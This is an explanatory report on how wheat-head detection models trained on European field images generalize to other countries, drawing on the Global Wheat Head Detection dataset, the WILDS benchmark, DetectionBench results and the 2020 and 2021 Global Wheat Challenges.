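# What crop and plant phenotyping datasets reveal about generalization across environments

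## What is plant phenotyping, and what counts as an environment?

Plant phenotyping is the measurement of plants' visible or physical traits, such as height, leaf area, disease severity, or the number of wheat heads per square metre. Breeders phenotype the offspring of their crosses to decide which to keep, and agronomists phenotype standing crops to decide how to manage a field. Since about 2015, researchers have used computer vision models for part of this work. The models analyse a photograph and return a count, a class such as "healthy" or "diseased", or a box around each plant organ. The photographs come from many farms and research stations in different years, usually with a record of where, when and how they were taken. Researchers can therefore train a model on photographs from some places and test it on photographs from others to measure how well it generalizes, meaning how well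 it works on data unlike its training data.

Counting wheat heads, the grain-bearing ears at the tops of the stems, is a typical phenotyping task. The number of heads per square metre is one of the main components of yield, along with the number of plants, the number of grains in each head and the weight of each grain, which breeders try to balance. Traditionally, people count the heads in the field. *Global Wheat Head Detection Challenges* (David, Ogidi and colleagues, 2023) describes two routines. In French trials, staff counted along two adjacent rows for one metre, about 0.35 square metres of crop. In Australian trials, two people each counted the heads inside a frame in the plot, and the researchers averaged the two results. The work is slow, and *Global Wheat Head Detection (GWHD) Dataset* (David, Madec and colleagues, 2020) puts the measurement error at around 10%.

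### Why breeders test at many sites

Even a careful count at one site would not be enough, because a breeder wants a cultivar that will do well in farmers' fields, which differ in rain, soil, temperature and disease. A cultivar is a genotype (a plant's genetic make-up) bred and grown as a named variety. *The statistical analysis of multi-environment data* (Malosetti, Ribaut and van Eeuwijk, 2013) treats the final state of a trait as the cumulative result of the genotype interacting with the environment, meaning the conditions in which the plant developed. In variety testing, an environment is a location combined with a time, such as one research station in one season (*Data synthesis for crop variety evaluation*, a 2020 review).

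Genotype-by-environment interaction exists when the difference between genotypes depends on the environment. Sometimes one cultivar's lead only widens or narrows from site to site. Breeders care most about crossovers, where the ranking reverses. *AMMI analysis of elite bread wheat (Triticum aestivum L.) selections* (Alemayehu, Kebede and Wada, 2025) reports yields from southern Ethiopia in the 2021 season, in tonnes per hectare, that include a crossover.

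| | Ade Koysha | Kokate | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cultivar Alidoro | 4.00 | 2.36 | 3.18 |
| Breeding line 238139 | 2.77 | 3.06 | 2.92 |

Alidoro wins by 1.23 tonnes at the first site and loses by 0.70 at the second. A breeder who had tested only at Kokate would have picked the other line. The standard model writes the yield of genotype *i* in environment *j* as a sum,

yᵢⱼ = μ + Gᵢ + Eⱼ + GEᵢⱼ

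where μ is the overall mean, Gᵢ the average advantage of the genotype, Eⱼ the average advantage of the environment, and GEᵢⱼ whatever remains. For Alidoro at Ade Koysha the terms are 3.05 + 0.13 + 0.34 + 0.48. Without the last term Alidoro would lead by the same 0.27 tonnes at both sites. Two sites in one season are thin evidence, and Malosetti and colleagues warn that a table of means alone cannot separate interaction from experimental error. In 2022, however, the Ethiopian team grew eleven genotypes at four locations with three replicate plots each, and the interaction was statistically significant. Location accounted for 82% of the variation in yield, genotype for 8.7% and interaction for 9.3%. The site mattered most by far, but a breeder chooses among genotypes, and there the interaction was as large as the genotypes' average differences.

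Reversals also occur among the best candidates. In the pigeonpea trials of *Multi-environment testing for G×E interactions* (2024), the two lines with the highest average yields, out of 39, swapped order between Ranchi and Bengaluru, with a gap of more than 600 kilograms per hectare at each site.

Breeders respond with multi-environment trials, growing the same genotypes at several locations for several years in the hope that the stresses there resemble those of future fields. Crespo-Herrera, Crossa and colleagues (2017) analysed eight years of trials at 426 locations in *Genetic Yield Gains In CIMMYT’s International Elite Spring Wheat Yield Trials*. The trials were run through CIMMYT, the international maize and wheat breeding centre in Mexico. If breeders want head counts as well as yields from trials this large, someone has to count the heads in every plot. Wu, Sun and colleagues (2026)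 describe a "phenotyping bottleneck" in *Application of deep learning in crop research*, which researchers hope to relieve with drones, better sensors, automated greenhouses and models that read the images.

### From a season to a session

For a vision model, images from one station in one season can differ as if they came from several places. Wheat heads emerge from the leaf sheath, change colour as they ripen, then bend and overlap. The wheat image datasets therefore use a smaller unit, the session, which is a set of images from one site, on one date, with one camera system. *Global Wheat Head Detection 2021* (David, Serouart and colleagues, 2021) adopted this unit so that researchers could study the effect of growth stage. The paper revises the Global Wheat Head Detection dataset, a shared collection of field photographs in which people have drawn a box around each head. At Gatton, in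 Queensland, 16 images from 8 September 2015 contain 39 heads, while 30 images from a month later contain 3,680.

Two sessions may differ in place, date, growth stage, cultivar, planting density, light, camera and image resolution, all of which affect the image. Cultivars differ in the size, colour and tilt of their heads and in whether they have awns, the long bristles on some wheats. In dense crops the heads hide one another, and with a wide-angle lens the heads near the edge of the frame appear from the side. These factors usually change together because each institution photographed its own trials with its own equipment. The two sessions below are from the wheat dataset, one from ETH Zurich and one from the French institute INRAE. Their dates and growth stages come from the 2021 version, and the other entries come from the 2020 version.

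| | ETHZ_1 | INRAE_1 |
|---|---|---|
| Place | Switzerland | Toulouse, France |
| Date | 6 June 2018 | 28 May 2019 |
| Growth stage | grain filling | filling to ripening |
| Number of genotypes | 354 | 7 |
| Seeds sown per m² | 400 | 300 |
| Distance between rows | 12.5 cm | 16 cm |
| Camera | Canon EOS 5D Mark II on a gantry, 3 m up | Sony RX0, handheld, 1.8 m up |
| Ground covered by one pixel, after rescaling | 0.55 mm | 0.28 mm |
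| Average heads per image | 69 | 21 |

Even the threefold difference in heads in the last row may not reflect a difference between the crops. Both sets of images have the same number of pixels, but a Swiss image covers nearly four times as much ground as a French one, which is enough to account for the difference. If a model scored well on one session and badly on the other, nobody could tell from the two scores which row was responsible.

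In the 2021 version, a few of the 47 sessions differ from one another in little more than one factor. Utokyo_1 and Utokyo_2 share a location, day and growth stage but use different sensors. KSU_3 and KSU_4, from Kansas State University, share a day and a platform but differ in growth stage. But wheat at two stages on the same day must be in different plots, and probably differs in cultivar or sowing date too.

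### Familiar and unfamiliar test data

A distribution shift is a difference between a model's training data and the data it meets in use. Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2020), in *WILDS*, a benchmark of ten datasets with shifts of this kind, give the idea a simple form. Each session *d* (their general word is "domain") has its own distribution P_d of images and labels. The training data are a mixture of sessions,

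P_train = Σ q_d P_d

with a weight q_d for each session, and the test data are another mixture with other weights. An in-distribution test uses fresh images from the training sessions. An out-of-distribution test uses sessions whose weight in training was zero.

Plant scientists commonly trained a model on part of a field trial and tested it on the rest, which is an in-distribution test. David and colleagues argued in 2020 that a good result on such a test does not guarantee good performance on new images from elsewhere.

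The usual way to train a model is to minimize the average error over all training examples, without using environment labels. Machine learning papers call this empirical risk minimization, and this report calls it ordinary training. In the standard training set of the 2021 wheat dataset, the largest session has 747 images and the smallest has 20, so the largest counts about 37 times as much in that average.

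A model may score lower on new sessions than on familiar ones because the new images are unfamiliar or because they are harder, so comparing the two scores does not isolate the effect of a shift. Koh and colleagues give the example of wheat, which farmers in some regions grow more densely. Crowded heads are harder for any model to detect, wherever it was trained. To separate the two causes, they train one model without the new sessions and another on a training set of similar size that includes some labelled images from them, then score both on the remaining images from those sessions. Because both models are tested on the same images, the gap between their scores is a better estimate of how much unfamiliarity lowers performance. The method needs labelled images from the new place, which most users lack.

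Distribution shift can cause model errors that look like genotype-by-environment interaction, even when the plants themselves show none. Suppose cultivar A has 500 heads per square metre and cultivar B has 460, at both of two sites. At the first site, a model detects 90% of each cultivar's heads, giving counts of 450 for A and 414 for B. At the second, the light makes A's heads hard to distinguish from the leaves, so the model detects only 75% of them but still 90% of B's, giving 375 for A and 414 for B. The breeder sees a crossover that never happened in the field. An error that was equal for all cultivars and sites would have done much less harm.

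### How to score a detector

Scoring a wheat head detector starts with deciding which of its predicted boxes are correct. Each is compared with a human-drawn box by box overlap, also known as intersection over union, which is the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover together. If both boxes are 80 pixels square, about the typical size of a labelled head in the 2020 dataset, and the predicted box sits 20 pixels too far to the left, the overlap is 4,800 / 8,000 = 0.60. At 30 pixels it is 0.45. The usual threshold is 0.5, so the first box counts as a correct detection and the second as a false alarm. If two predicted boxes land on the same head, only the more confident one counts as correct.

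Now suppose a photograph shows 50 heads, and a model draws 45 boxes, 38 of them correct. It has raised 7 false alarms and missed 12 heads. Detection accuracy divides the correct detections by the sum of correct detections, false alarms and misses:

38 / (38 + 7 + 12) = 0.67

A breeder who only wanted the count would be happier, since 45 is just 10% below 50. The false alarms offset some of the misses here, but they may not in the next field.

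The wheat benchmarks average this accuracy over the images in each session, then average over the sessions. If one session had 400 images at 0.80 and another had 20 images at 0.40, the average over all images would be 0.78, while the session average would be 0.60. The session average is the better guide for someone opening a new site, who has no reason to expect the site to resemble the largest session.

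The other common score is mean average precision at an overlap of one half, or mAP@50. A detector gives every box a confidence, and keeping only the most confident boxes gives few false alarms but many misses. Average precision summarizes performance across all confidence cutoffs. The scorer goes down the list of boxes from the most to the least confident and plots precision (the share of boxes so far that are correct) against recall (the share of all heads found so far). The score is the area under that curve, with precision at each point set to the best value reached at that recall or any higher one. "Mean" refers to averaging over types of object, and wheat head detection has only one.

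Suppose that in the photograph above the 30 most confident boxes are all correct, the next 7 are false and the last 8 are correct. Precision stays at 1.0 up to a recall of 30/50, or 0.60. From there to a recall of 38/50, or 0.76, its best value is 38/45, or 0.84. The area is 0.60 × 1.0 + 0.16 × 0.84, about 0.74. (In practice the scorer pools the boxes from the whole test set.) The same 45 boxes score 0.74 on mAP@50 and 0.67 on detection accuracy, so figures from the two measures should never be compared with each other. The two also respond differently to a new environment, because detection accuracy depends on the confidence cut-off the user chooses, and a cut-off that suits familiar images may work poorly elsewhere.

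### Ten years of specialist models

*Deep learning in plant phenotyping* (Ubbens, Stavness and colleagues, 2025) reviews the first decade of deep learning in the field. In the 2000s, automated greenhouse photo booths, carts and drones began to produce more images than plant scientists could handle. Conventional image analysis could extract geometry, colour and reflectance, but each pipeline took a lot of work to build and had to handle many awkward cases. Deep learning uses many-layered neural networks that learn from labelled examples, so it moved the effort from writing rules to collecting data. The first specialist models appeared between 2015 and 2017. They classified leaf diseases, helped by the PlantVillage collection of leaf photographs, and counted leaves and other organs, typically outperforming the older methods.

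The models performed worse when people tried them on their own images. Ubbens and colleagues call this problem domain shift, date its first descriptions to around 2017, and consider it the biggest obstacle to practical use. Even very large datasets at the time could cover few genotypes, growth stages, backgrounds or cameras. From 2018, researchers assembled more varied collections, including the wheat dataset, and tried synthetic images and ways of adapting models to new sites. Since 2023, they have also tried very large vision models trained on general imagery.

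Ubbens and colleagues judge the problem to be "largely unsolved" because most specialist models in the literature will perform poorly on a new user's images unless someone re-trains them on labelled images that match. This is the opinion of four researchers in a short retrospective with no new measurements, but two of them, Ian Stavness and Wei Guo, helped to build the wheat dataset and have little obvious reason to understate the field's progress. They add that re-training is rarely practical, since breeders and agronomists seldom have the skills for it and labelling enough images can use up the time that the model was meant to save. One group that used a detector to count maize kernels estimated that labelling took roughly 100 hours. It still found the tool worthwhile, though it also ran into domain shift when the cameras differed.

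## How much accuracy do wheat detectors lose in a new country?

In 2021 the WILDS team trained a standard detector on European photographs from the wheat dataset. Its detection accuracy was 77.1% on new images from the European sessions and 51.2% on images from Australia and North America. A control experiment suggests that about half of the loss occurred because the new fields were unfamiliar, and the rest because they were harder for any detector. The loss ranged from almost nothing in a Canadian session to 31 percentage points in one from Arizona.

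### The images and their labels

The first version of the dataset, from 2020, has 4,698 images from nine institutions in seven countries. David and colleagues started from 2,219 photographs, rescaled them so that the heads would appear at similar sizes, and cut each photograph into between one and six squares of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels.

Several institutions had already drawn boxes around the wheat heads in their photographs. For the remaining photographs, the team trained a detector on one Japanese and one French set and had people correct the boxes it proposed, which was four times as fast as drawing every box by hand. Two reviewers from outside the contributing institution then checked the labels. Some heads are still a matter of judgement. The team labelled a partly hidden head only if at least one spikelet (a small cluster within the head) was visible, and a head at the edge of an image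 only if more than 30% of its base was inside. A box around a head that falls just short of these limits counts as a false alarm, so even an excellent detector would score below 100%.

David and colleagues also ran the first test across continents. They trained on 3,422 images from Europe and North America and tested on 1,276 from Australia, Japan and China. Their detector, Faster R-CNN, first proposes regions that may contain an object and then classifies each one. It reached an mAP@50 of 0.77. Its root mean square counting error was 12.6 heads per image, or 39% of the average count, about four times the error of people counting in the field. Working out how much of that error came from the new continents would also require the detector's score on images like those it was trained on.

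Many people come across this version through Ultralytics' software for YOLO, a popular family of detectors. The software's *Global Wheat Head Dataset* page lists 3,422 training, 748 validation and 1,276 test images. The training and test images already add up to the full 4,698, so the validation images aren't additional. They come from the training set, and a good validation score in this package therefore doesn't show how well a detector works in new fields.

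For the 2021 version, David and colleagues removed some poor images, relabelled the rest and added 1,722 images. They also added five countries to the dataset (the United States, Mexico, Sudan, Norway and Belgium). The 2021 version has 6,515 images and 275,187 labelled heads from 47 sessions, contributed by 16 institutions in 12 countries. To check how varied the images were, the team ran them through a network trained on everyday photographs and plotted its output in two dimensions. The plot showed that the 2020 test images were a biased sample compared with the training images, and that the added sessions were spread more evenly across the plot.

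Coverage is still uneven. Europe supplies 56% of the images, and France alone supplies more than a third. Only 30 images come from Africa, all from one station in Sudan, and none come from South America or South Asia.

### A European detector abroad

Koh and colleagues re-split the 2021 version so that training and test images came from different continents. They also held back some images from each European session to test on the same sessions used in training. The last column below gives the average accuracy of three training runs.

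| Set | Places | Sessions | Images | Detection accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training | France, Switzerland, UK, Belgium, Norway | 18 | 2,943 | |
| Familiar test | the same sessions | 18 | 357 | 77.1% |
| Validation in new places | Japan, China, Sudan | 8 | 1,424 | 68.6% |
| Test in new places | Australia, US, Mexico, Canada | 21 | 1,434 | 51.2% |

A further 357 European images served as a familiar validation set, where the detector scored 77.4%.

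If false alarms and misses were equally common, a detector with an accuracy of 77.1% would find 87 of every 100 heads and draw 13 false boxes. At 51.2%, it would find 68 and draw 32 false boxes. The count would still be right in both places because the errors would cancel out, but measurements of individual heads, such as their size or health, would be less reliable.

These are historical figures, again from a Faster R-CNN, which Koh and colleagues pretrained on everyday photographs and then trained on the wheat images for up to ten passes. They did not use data augmentation, the routine practice of randomly altering training images (by flipping or recolouring them, for instance) to make a model less dependent on incidental features. They suggest that augmentation might narrow the gap, though David and colleagues still saw gaps with it in the 2020 version. Koh and colleagues also selected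 datasets for WILDS partly because the drops were large, and left out several whose shifts did little harm, so the wheat result does not show how common such drops are.

Accuracy dropped 8.5 points in Japan, China and Sudan, about a third of the 25.9 points lost in Australia and North America. Part of this difference may be artificial, because the team used the Asian and Sudanese images to choose the training settings and decide when to stop training. But the difference is large, and it suggests that "a new country" is too broad a description of the conditions a detector is tested in.

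### Harder fields or unfamiliar ones

To separate the effect of harder images from that of unfamiliar ones, Koh and colleagues trained a second detector as a control, partly on images from the new places. They split each of the 21 test sessions randomly in half and replaced some of the European training images with one half, so that about a quarter of this mixed detector's training images came from the test sessions. They tested both detectors on the other halves.

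| Training images | Test images | Detection accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Europe | European sessions | 77.1% |
| Europe plus half of each new session | other half of each new session | 63.3% |
| Europe | the same other half | 49.6% |

The European detector has 49.6% here instead of 51.2% because only half of the test images remain. Its total loss is

77.1 − 49.6 = 27.5 points.

The European detector scored 77.1 at home and 49.6 in the new sessions, a loss of 27.5 points. A detector that had trained on images from the new sessions scored 63.3 there, so 13.8 points of the loss reflect harder images. The remaining 13.7 points are the estimated effect of the shift to unfamiliar sessions. Attributing the whole loss to the shift would overstate its effect by a factor of two.

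The 13.7-point gap is too large to be explained by random variation between training runs. The standard deviations over three runs were 1.7 and 1.9 points, so the standard error of the gap is about 1.5 points. The gap also remains when every image, rather than every session, has equal weight. Averaged this way from the published session scores, the two detectors reach about 63.8% and 47.9%, which widens the gap to 15.9 points.

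The division into halves is less certain because it treats 77.1% and 63.3% as one detector's scores on easy and hard images, but they come from separately trained models. The mixed detector was trained on about 700 fewer European images, and the published comparison doesn't report its accuracy in Europe. If it had scored 74% there, for example, the share due to harder images would have been smaller.

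Koh and colleagues point out that a model trained on both the old and new sessions may do worse on the new ones than a model trained only on those. They also reused training settings chosen for performance in new places. Both choices would lower the 63.3% and lead them to underestimate how much accuracy a model loses on unfamiliar sessions.

A bias in the other direction seems to me larger in principle, because images from one session resemble one another. The mixed detector trained on photographs of the same trial as its test images, taken on the same day with the same camera. A breeder opening a new site could match that only by labelling many photographs there, and next year's photographs would differ again. The 63.3% is better understood as an upper limit for that detector than as the accuracy a user could expect from adding some local data.

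The 200 images from the Canadian session were cut in pairs from 100 photographs, so with a random split, about half of the test images have their partner in the training set. Yet the mixed detector gained only 1.2 points there, the least of any session. The European detector was already doing well, and the near-duplicates added little. In the other test sessions, each image comes from its own photograph, so training and test images are less alike.

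### Twenty-one sessions, from 1 point to 31

Koh and colleagues also broke the comparison down by session. Each session's name is an abbreviation for an institution or project, followed by a number. KSU is Kansas State University, UQ is the University of Queensland, Usask is the University of Saskatchewan, and Terraref is a research project with a camera gantry in Arizona. The gap is accuracy with local training images minus accuracy without them.

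| Session | Place | Test images | Trained on Europe only | Trained with local images | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terraref_1 | Maricopa, US | 72 | 17.9 | 48.9 | 31.0 |
| KSU_3 | Manhattan, US | 48 | 48.9 | 73.3 | 24.4 |
| UQ_10 | Gatton, Australia | 53 | 39.6 | 61.7 | 22.1 |
| KSU_2 | Manhattan, US | 50 | 52.7 | 73.6 | 20.9 |
| KSU_1 | Manhattan, US | 50 | 53.2 | 73.5 | 20.3 |
| KSU_4 | Manhattan, US | 30 | 48.7 | 68.3 | 19.6 |
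| Terraref_2 | Maricopa, US | 53 | 16.0 | 34.7 | 18.7 |
| CIMMYT_2 | Ciudad Obregón, Mexico | 39 | 58.2 | 76.1 | 17.9 |
| UQ_11 | Gatton, Australia | 42 | 33.5 | 50.4 | 16.9 |
| UQ_5 | Gatton, Australia | 15 | 38.6 | 54.4 | 15.8 |
| CIMMYT_1 | Ciudad Obregón, Mexico | 35 | 48.0 | 63.1 | 15.1 |
| UQ_1 | Gatton, Australia | 11 | 29.0 | 41.8 | 12.8 |
| UQ_8 | McAllister, Australia | 21 | 46.5 | 58.6 | 12.1 |
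| UQ_9 | Brookstead, Australia | 17 | 43.6 | 54.7 | 11.1 |
| UQ_4 | Gatton, Australia | 15 | 60.6 | 68.8 | 8.2 |
| UQ_7 | Gatton, Australia | 9 | 62.8 | 68.9 | 6.1 |
| UQ_2 | Gatton, Australia | 8 | 76.5 | 81.6 | 5.1 |
| UQ_6 | Gatton, Australia | 15 | 71.9 | 75.8 | 3.9 |
| CIMMYT_3 | Ciudad Obregón, Mexico | 30 | 63.3 | 65.6 | 2.3 |
| UQ_3 | Gatton, Australia | 7 | 54.3 | 56.4 | 2.1 |
| Usask_1 | Saskatoon, Canada | 100 | 77.1 | 78.3 | 1.2 |

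(For UQ_8 the paper prints a gap of 11.1, but its two accuracies differ by 12.1.)

Publications differ on which continents this comparison covers. Koh and colleagues write in a caption that the test images come from Africa and North America, and the 2021 dataset paper describes a WILDS split with Sudan in the test set and Australia in validation. Both may reflect an earlier split. The full list of sessions in the WILDS paper puts Sudan in validation and Australia in the test set, and the image counts match that list. The 720 images in the comparison are about half of the 1,434 in the official test set, and they include 213 from Australia and none from Sudan.

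Averaged across sessions in each country, the European detector scored 77.1% in Canada (a gap of 1.2 points), 56.5% in Mexico (11.8), 50.6% in Australia (10.6) and 39.6% in the United States (22.5). The Canadian figure comes from one session at one station, and scores varied widely within the other countries.

Koh and colleagues could explain only some of this. The Arizona images were hard even for the detector that had trained on some of them, which they attribute to strong contrast and to heads hidden under leaves. The mixed detector scored between 68% and 74% on the Kansas images, so these were not especially hard, but the European detector lost about 20 points or more in every Kansas session. Those four sessions differed mainly in growth stage and had similar scores, so Koh and colleagues doubt that growth stage is a main cause of the drop. They conclude that the site, along with its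 cultivars and camera, has a large effect, and that the other causes are unclear.

The evidence on growth stage is suggestive at most, because it comes from a single station and the stages were judged by eye from the colour of the leaves and heads. The conclusion about sites also needs qualifying, because sessions from one place can differ considerably. The three Mexican sessions were all photographed from a cart at the same location, within six days and just after flowering, yet two have gaps of 15 and 18 points and the third has a gap of 2. Something not captured in the session records, perhaps the cultivars in each trial, must explain the difference.

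Crowding could explain the difference between two Australian sessions, UQ_5 and UQ_6, which come from the same station, five days apart. The European detector scored 38.6% on UQ_5, which has about 123 heads per image, and 71.9% on UQ_6, which has about 38. But the Arizona images have the lowest scores of all, even though they are among the sparsest in the test set, with 23 and 12 heads each, so crowding can't explain most of the accuracy loss.

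Small sessions add noise to the overall score. In UQ_2, 88% of the images show no wheat heads. An empty image scores 100% if the detector draws no box and 0% if it draws one, so a single false box on an empty image lowers the accuracy of this session, which has eight test images, by 12.5 points. That lowers the overall score by 0.6 points, because each of the 21 sessions counts equally. The Arizona sessions account for little of the mean gap, which would be 12.5 points without them instead of 13.7.

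### Nine newer detectors, by country

In 2026 DetectionBench, an open-source benchmarking project by Saumya Kumaar Saksena, published results for nine newer detectors fine-tuned on the wheat dataset. Six are YOLO models, which predict all boxes in one pass over the image. The other three are versions of RF-DETR, which is built on the transformer, the type of network that language models also use. On the whole test set, YOLOv11x had the highest mAP@50, at 74.3, and RF-DETR Nano had the lowest, at 53.8.

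The table combines results by country from DetectionBench's *YOLOv8s Finetuned on Global Wheat Head Dataset* and its equivalent pages for YOLOv8m, RF-DETR Small and RF-DETR Nano. All scores are mAP@50.

| Country | Test images | YOLOv8s | YOLOv8m | RF-DETR Small | RF-DETR Nano |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | 200 | 89.2 | 89.5 | 83.8 | 79.8 |
| Sudan | 30 | 71.9 | 72.5 | 72.8 | 61.4 |
| Mexico | 205 | 71.3 | 72.7 | 63.8 | 54.5 |
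| Japan | 60 | 67.4 | 66.0 | 69.6 | 61.1 |
| Australia | 281 | 63.7 | 69.0 | 55.3 | 35.4 |
| United States | 605 | 62.9 | 60.9 | 64.8 | 58.7 |
| All | 1,381 | 68.3 | 69.6 | 64.5 | 53.8 |

YOLOv8s scored 26 points higher in China than in the United States, a larger gap than the 20 points between the best and worst of the nine detectors on the full test set. For RF-DETR Nano, the spread between countries was 44 points. A breeder choosing among these models would learn more from the results for a similar site than from the overall ranking, if the table included one.

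According to a summary of Saksena's *Beyond the Aggregate Score*, all nine detectors did best in China. The hardest country varied by detector. Most of the YOLO models did worst in the United States, while all three RF-DETR models did worst in Australia.

Image size may explain some of the Australian result. RF-DETR Nano shrinks each image to 384 pixels across and RF-DETR Small to 512, while the two YOLOv8 models work at 640. A typical head, 77 pixels across in the original image, shrinks to about 29 pixels for RF-DETR Nano and 48 for the YOLO models. The Australian test images average 78 heads each, compared with 48 in the Chinese images and 41 in the American ones, and tightly packed heads merge first when an image shrinks. Nobody has tested this explanation by running the same detector at several image sizes, and DetectionBench gives results for only one training run per model.

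The difference between these figures and the WILDS ones is not evidence of progress, because the test sets appear to differ. The numbers of images from each country match the test set of the 2021 Global Wheat Challenge, a public competition. Unlike the WILDS test set, it includes China, Japan and Sudan, and it leaves out Canada and the six Australian sessions from 2015. According to *Global Wheat Head Dataset 2021*, the preprint of the dataset paper (David, Serouart and colleagues, 2021), the competition's training images all came from Europe, as in WILDS.

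The scores differ too. DetectionBench reports that at its chosen confidence cut-off, YOLOv8s had a precision of 79.9% and a recall of 62.5%. Detection accuracy follows from these two numbers:

1 / (1/0.799 + 1/0.625 − 1) = 0.54

An mAP@50 of 68.3 corresponds to a detection accuracy of about 54% for the same detector on the same images. The same conversion gives about 60% for YOLOv11x. Neither percentage is a WILDS score, because both pool the heads from all images instead of averaging over sessions. The United States accounts for 44% of those images.

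DetectionBench's table shows how unevenly newer detectors perform in unfamiliar places, but not how much accuracy they lose there, because it doesn't report accuracy on familiar European images and has no control like the one in WILDS. The American results can be partly interpreted because they use the same six sessions as WILDS. About 250 of the 605 American images are from Arizona, and these remained hard for the 2021 detector after local training. The other 355 are from Kansas, where local training had recovered about 20 points.

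Most of the countries in the table are also represented by a narrow sample of their wheat. The Chinese images come from one station, Baima, on two dates a week apart in May 2020. The Mexican images come from one location within six days, and the Sudanese and Japanese images from a single session each. Saksena warns that the scores for Sudan and Japan are less stable because the samples are small. A detector that scores 89 on the Chinese images could score very differently on Chinese wheat from another province or season.

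## What did the wheat competitions show about testing and winning models?

Koh and colleagues trained their wheat detector with a standard recipe, so their figures don't show how well a determined team could do. The makers of the wheat dataset tested that in two open competitions, the Global Wheat Challenges of 2020 and 2021. On 18 sessions from outside Europe, the best 2021 entry reached a detection accuracy of 0.700, compared with 0.474 for the organizers' baseline. The rankings also depended on how scores were averaged. When the organizers rescored the 2020 entries with a different average, the first-place team fell to third and the third-place team fell below 100th.

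### Two contests with different rules

Both contests gave competitors labelled images, mostly from Europe, and asked them to draw boxes around the wheat heads in images from other continents. Competitors could check their entries up to 50 times against a validation set with hidden labels, and the organizers then ranked the final entries on a test set. The other rules changed between the two years.

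| | 2020 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Host | Kaggle | AIcrowd |
| Competitors | 2,245 | 432 |
| Prize money | $15,000 | $4,000 |
| Training images | Europe and Canada | Europe (18 sessions) |
| Validation images | random draw from ten sessions in Australia, Japan and China | 11 sessions in Australia, Japan, China and Canada |
| Test images | the rest of the same ten sessions | 18 other sessions in Australia, Japan, China, Sudan, Mexico and the United States |
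| Box overlap required | 0.50 to 0.75, averaged over six thresholds | 0.50 |
| Score averaged over | images | images within a session, then sessions |

(The rules that AIcrowd published for 2021 still list Canada as a training region, but the organizers moved the Canadian session into validation.)

The 2020 validation and test images came from the same sessions, so a team that tuned its confidence cut-off to maximize its validation score was also tuning it to the cameras, light and cultivars of the test. The contest did measure generalization from Europe and Canada to Asia and Australia, but only to places where competitors had already had 50 tries on the validation images.

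The average was the other weakness. Of the 1,276 validation and test images in the published 2020 dataset, 994 (78%) come from Tsukuba in Japan, where researchers photographed them on a single day. Suppose a team changes its detector so that it gains 2 points at Tsukuba and loses 5 points everywhere else. The image average rises by

0.78 × 2 − 0.22 × 5 = 0.5 points.

If the ten sessions count equally, two of them gain 2 points, eight lose 5, and the score falls by 3.6 points.

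In *Global Wheat Challenge 2020*, David, Ogidi and colleagues (2021) rescored a sample of the entries by session average. The team that had come second moved up to first, the ninth moved to second, the original winner dropped to third, and the team that had come third fell below hundredth. The original top three had finished within 0.6 points of one another, so a small change could reorder them, but the fall from third to below hundredth was much larger. The entries scored between about 0.3 and 0.6 by session average, whereas their original scores had all been between 0.65 and 0.70.

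Even the new leader generalized less well than it seemed to. The organizers ran it, as submitted, on the sessions they were adding for 2021. It beat an older Faster R-CNN by 5 points on average, but in only 16 of 27 sessions. Coin tosses would give 16 or more wins about one time in five. After the organizers retrained it on the 2021 training images, it beat the Faster R-CNN in every session, so its original training data were probably part of the problem.

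### What the winners did

The six prize-winning teams took existing open-source detectors (versions of YOLO, EfficientDet and Faster R-CNN) and added techniques that are common in data competitions but rare in plant phenotyping. None of them used a module built for domain adaptation, although the organizers had expected such modules or new architectures.

Competitors mixed images during training. Mixup overlays two semi-transparent photographs, cutmix pastes a patch of one photograph into another, and mosaic rescales four photographs and tiles them into one. The labelled boxes move with the wheat heads, so the detector trains on sizes and backgrounds that no single photograph contains. Some 2020 competitors also noticed that the organizers had cut many images out of larger photographs, so they pieced the originals back together and cut new squares at random.

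Most of the teams then built an ensemble by training several models on different parts of the training data and combining their predictions. The leading 2020 teams divided the images at random, while the 2021 winner divided them by session, which made its models differ more from one another. All six teams used test-time augmentation, running their models on several altered copies of each photograph, such as mirror images. Weighted boxes fusion merged the boxes around each head into one, giving the more confident boxes more influence on its position.

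All six teams also used pseudo-labelling. They ran a trained detector on unlabelled images, then trained it further on a mixture of its predicted boxes and the boxes people had drawn. The 2020 competitors never saw the test images, so their code had to label the images, retrain the detector and predict again automatically.

Pseudo-labelling complicates the claim that nobody used domain adaptation. The unlabelled images came from the new continents, so the detectors had already adjusted to those places, and in 2020 to the test sessions themselves. In 2021, according to David and colleagues, the winners pseudo-labelled the validation images, which came from different sessions than the test images. A breeder could also pseudo-label a batch of photographs from a new field, but a downloaded detector run there without this step would not have adjusted to the field.

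The 2020 winners credited their success to augmentation and pseudo-labelling. The organizers tested image mixing on its own, with one EfficientDet model and the 2020 data, and the results contradicted part of this explanation.

| Changes to training images | Session average | Image average |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.453 | 0.655 |
| Routine single-image changes, such as blurring | 0.498 | 0.704 |
| Routine changes and cutmix | 0.501 | 0.686 |
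| Routine changes and mixup | 0.438 | 0.687 |
| Routine changes, cutmix and mixup | 0.358 | 0.508 |

Routine changes helped, but mixup, which all three 2020 winners had used, did harm. Adding it to the routine changes lowered the score by 6 points when averaged by session but by only 2 when averaged by image, so most of the harm would not have shown up in the contest's own score. However, the organizers applied mixup to half of the training images, while the winning entry had used it with a probability of only 0.165, so it may be harmless at lower rates.

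Nobody has measured how much each technique contributed to the 2021 winner's 22.6-point lead over the baseline. The baseline was easy to beat because it was a single Faster R-CNN that shrank every image to 512 pixels across. The second-placed team of 2021 enlarged its images to 1,600 pixels, which may have helped it find small heads, and scored 0.695. The winning scores of 0.690 in 2020 and 0.700 in 2021 don't show how much the models improved, because they come from different measures and different test images.

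### The same fields were hard for everyone

David and colleagues trained three detectors on the 2021 training images and compared them session by session. The detectors were the baseline, the 2021 winner, and the 2020 entry that ranked first by session average. Roughly the same sessions were easy or hard for all three. Even the 2021 winner's accuracy ranged from about 0.2 to 0.8 across sessions.

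Detectors with the same training data may share the same gaps, so this agreement doesn't prove that the images are hard in themselves. Two French sessions, Arvalis_4 and Arvalis_11, are better evidence because they gave low scores even though they were in the training set. David and colleagues blame low image resolution for the low scores on Arvalis_4. For Arvalis_11, they blame a combination of bending heads and awns, which also affects two Australian sessions. In Arizona, where the images stayed hard even after local training in WILDS, they blame harsh light and heads that were still partly inside the stalk. Improving the photographs at such sites might help more than improving the detector, and David and colleagues suggest that a strict imaging protocol would reduce false alarms.

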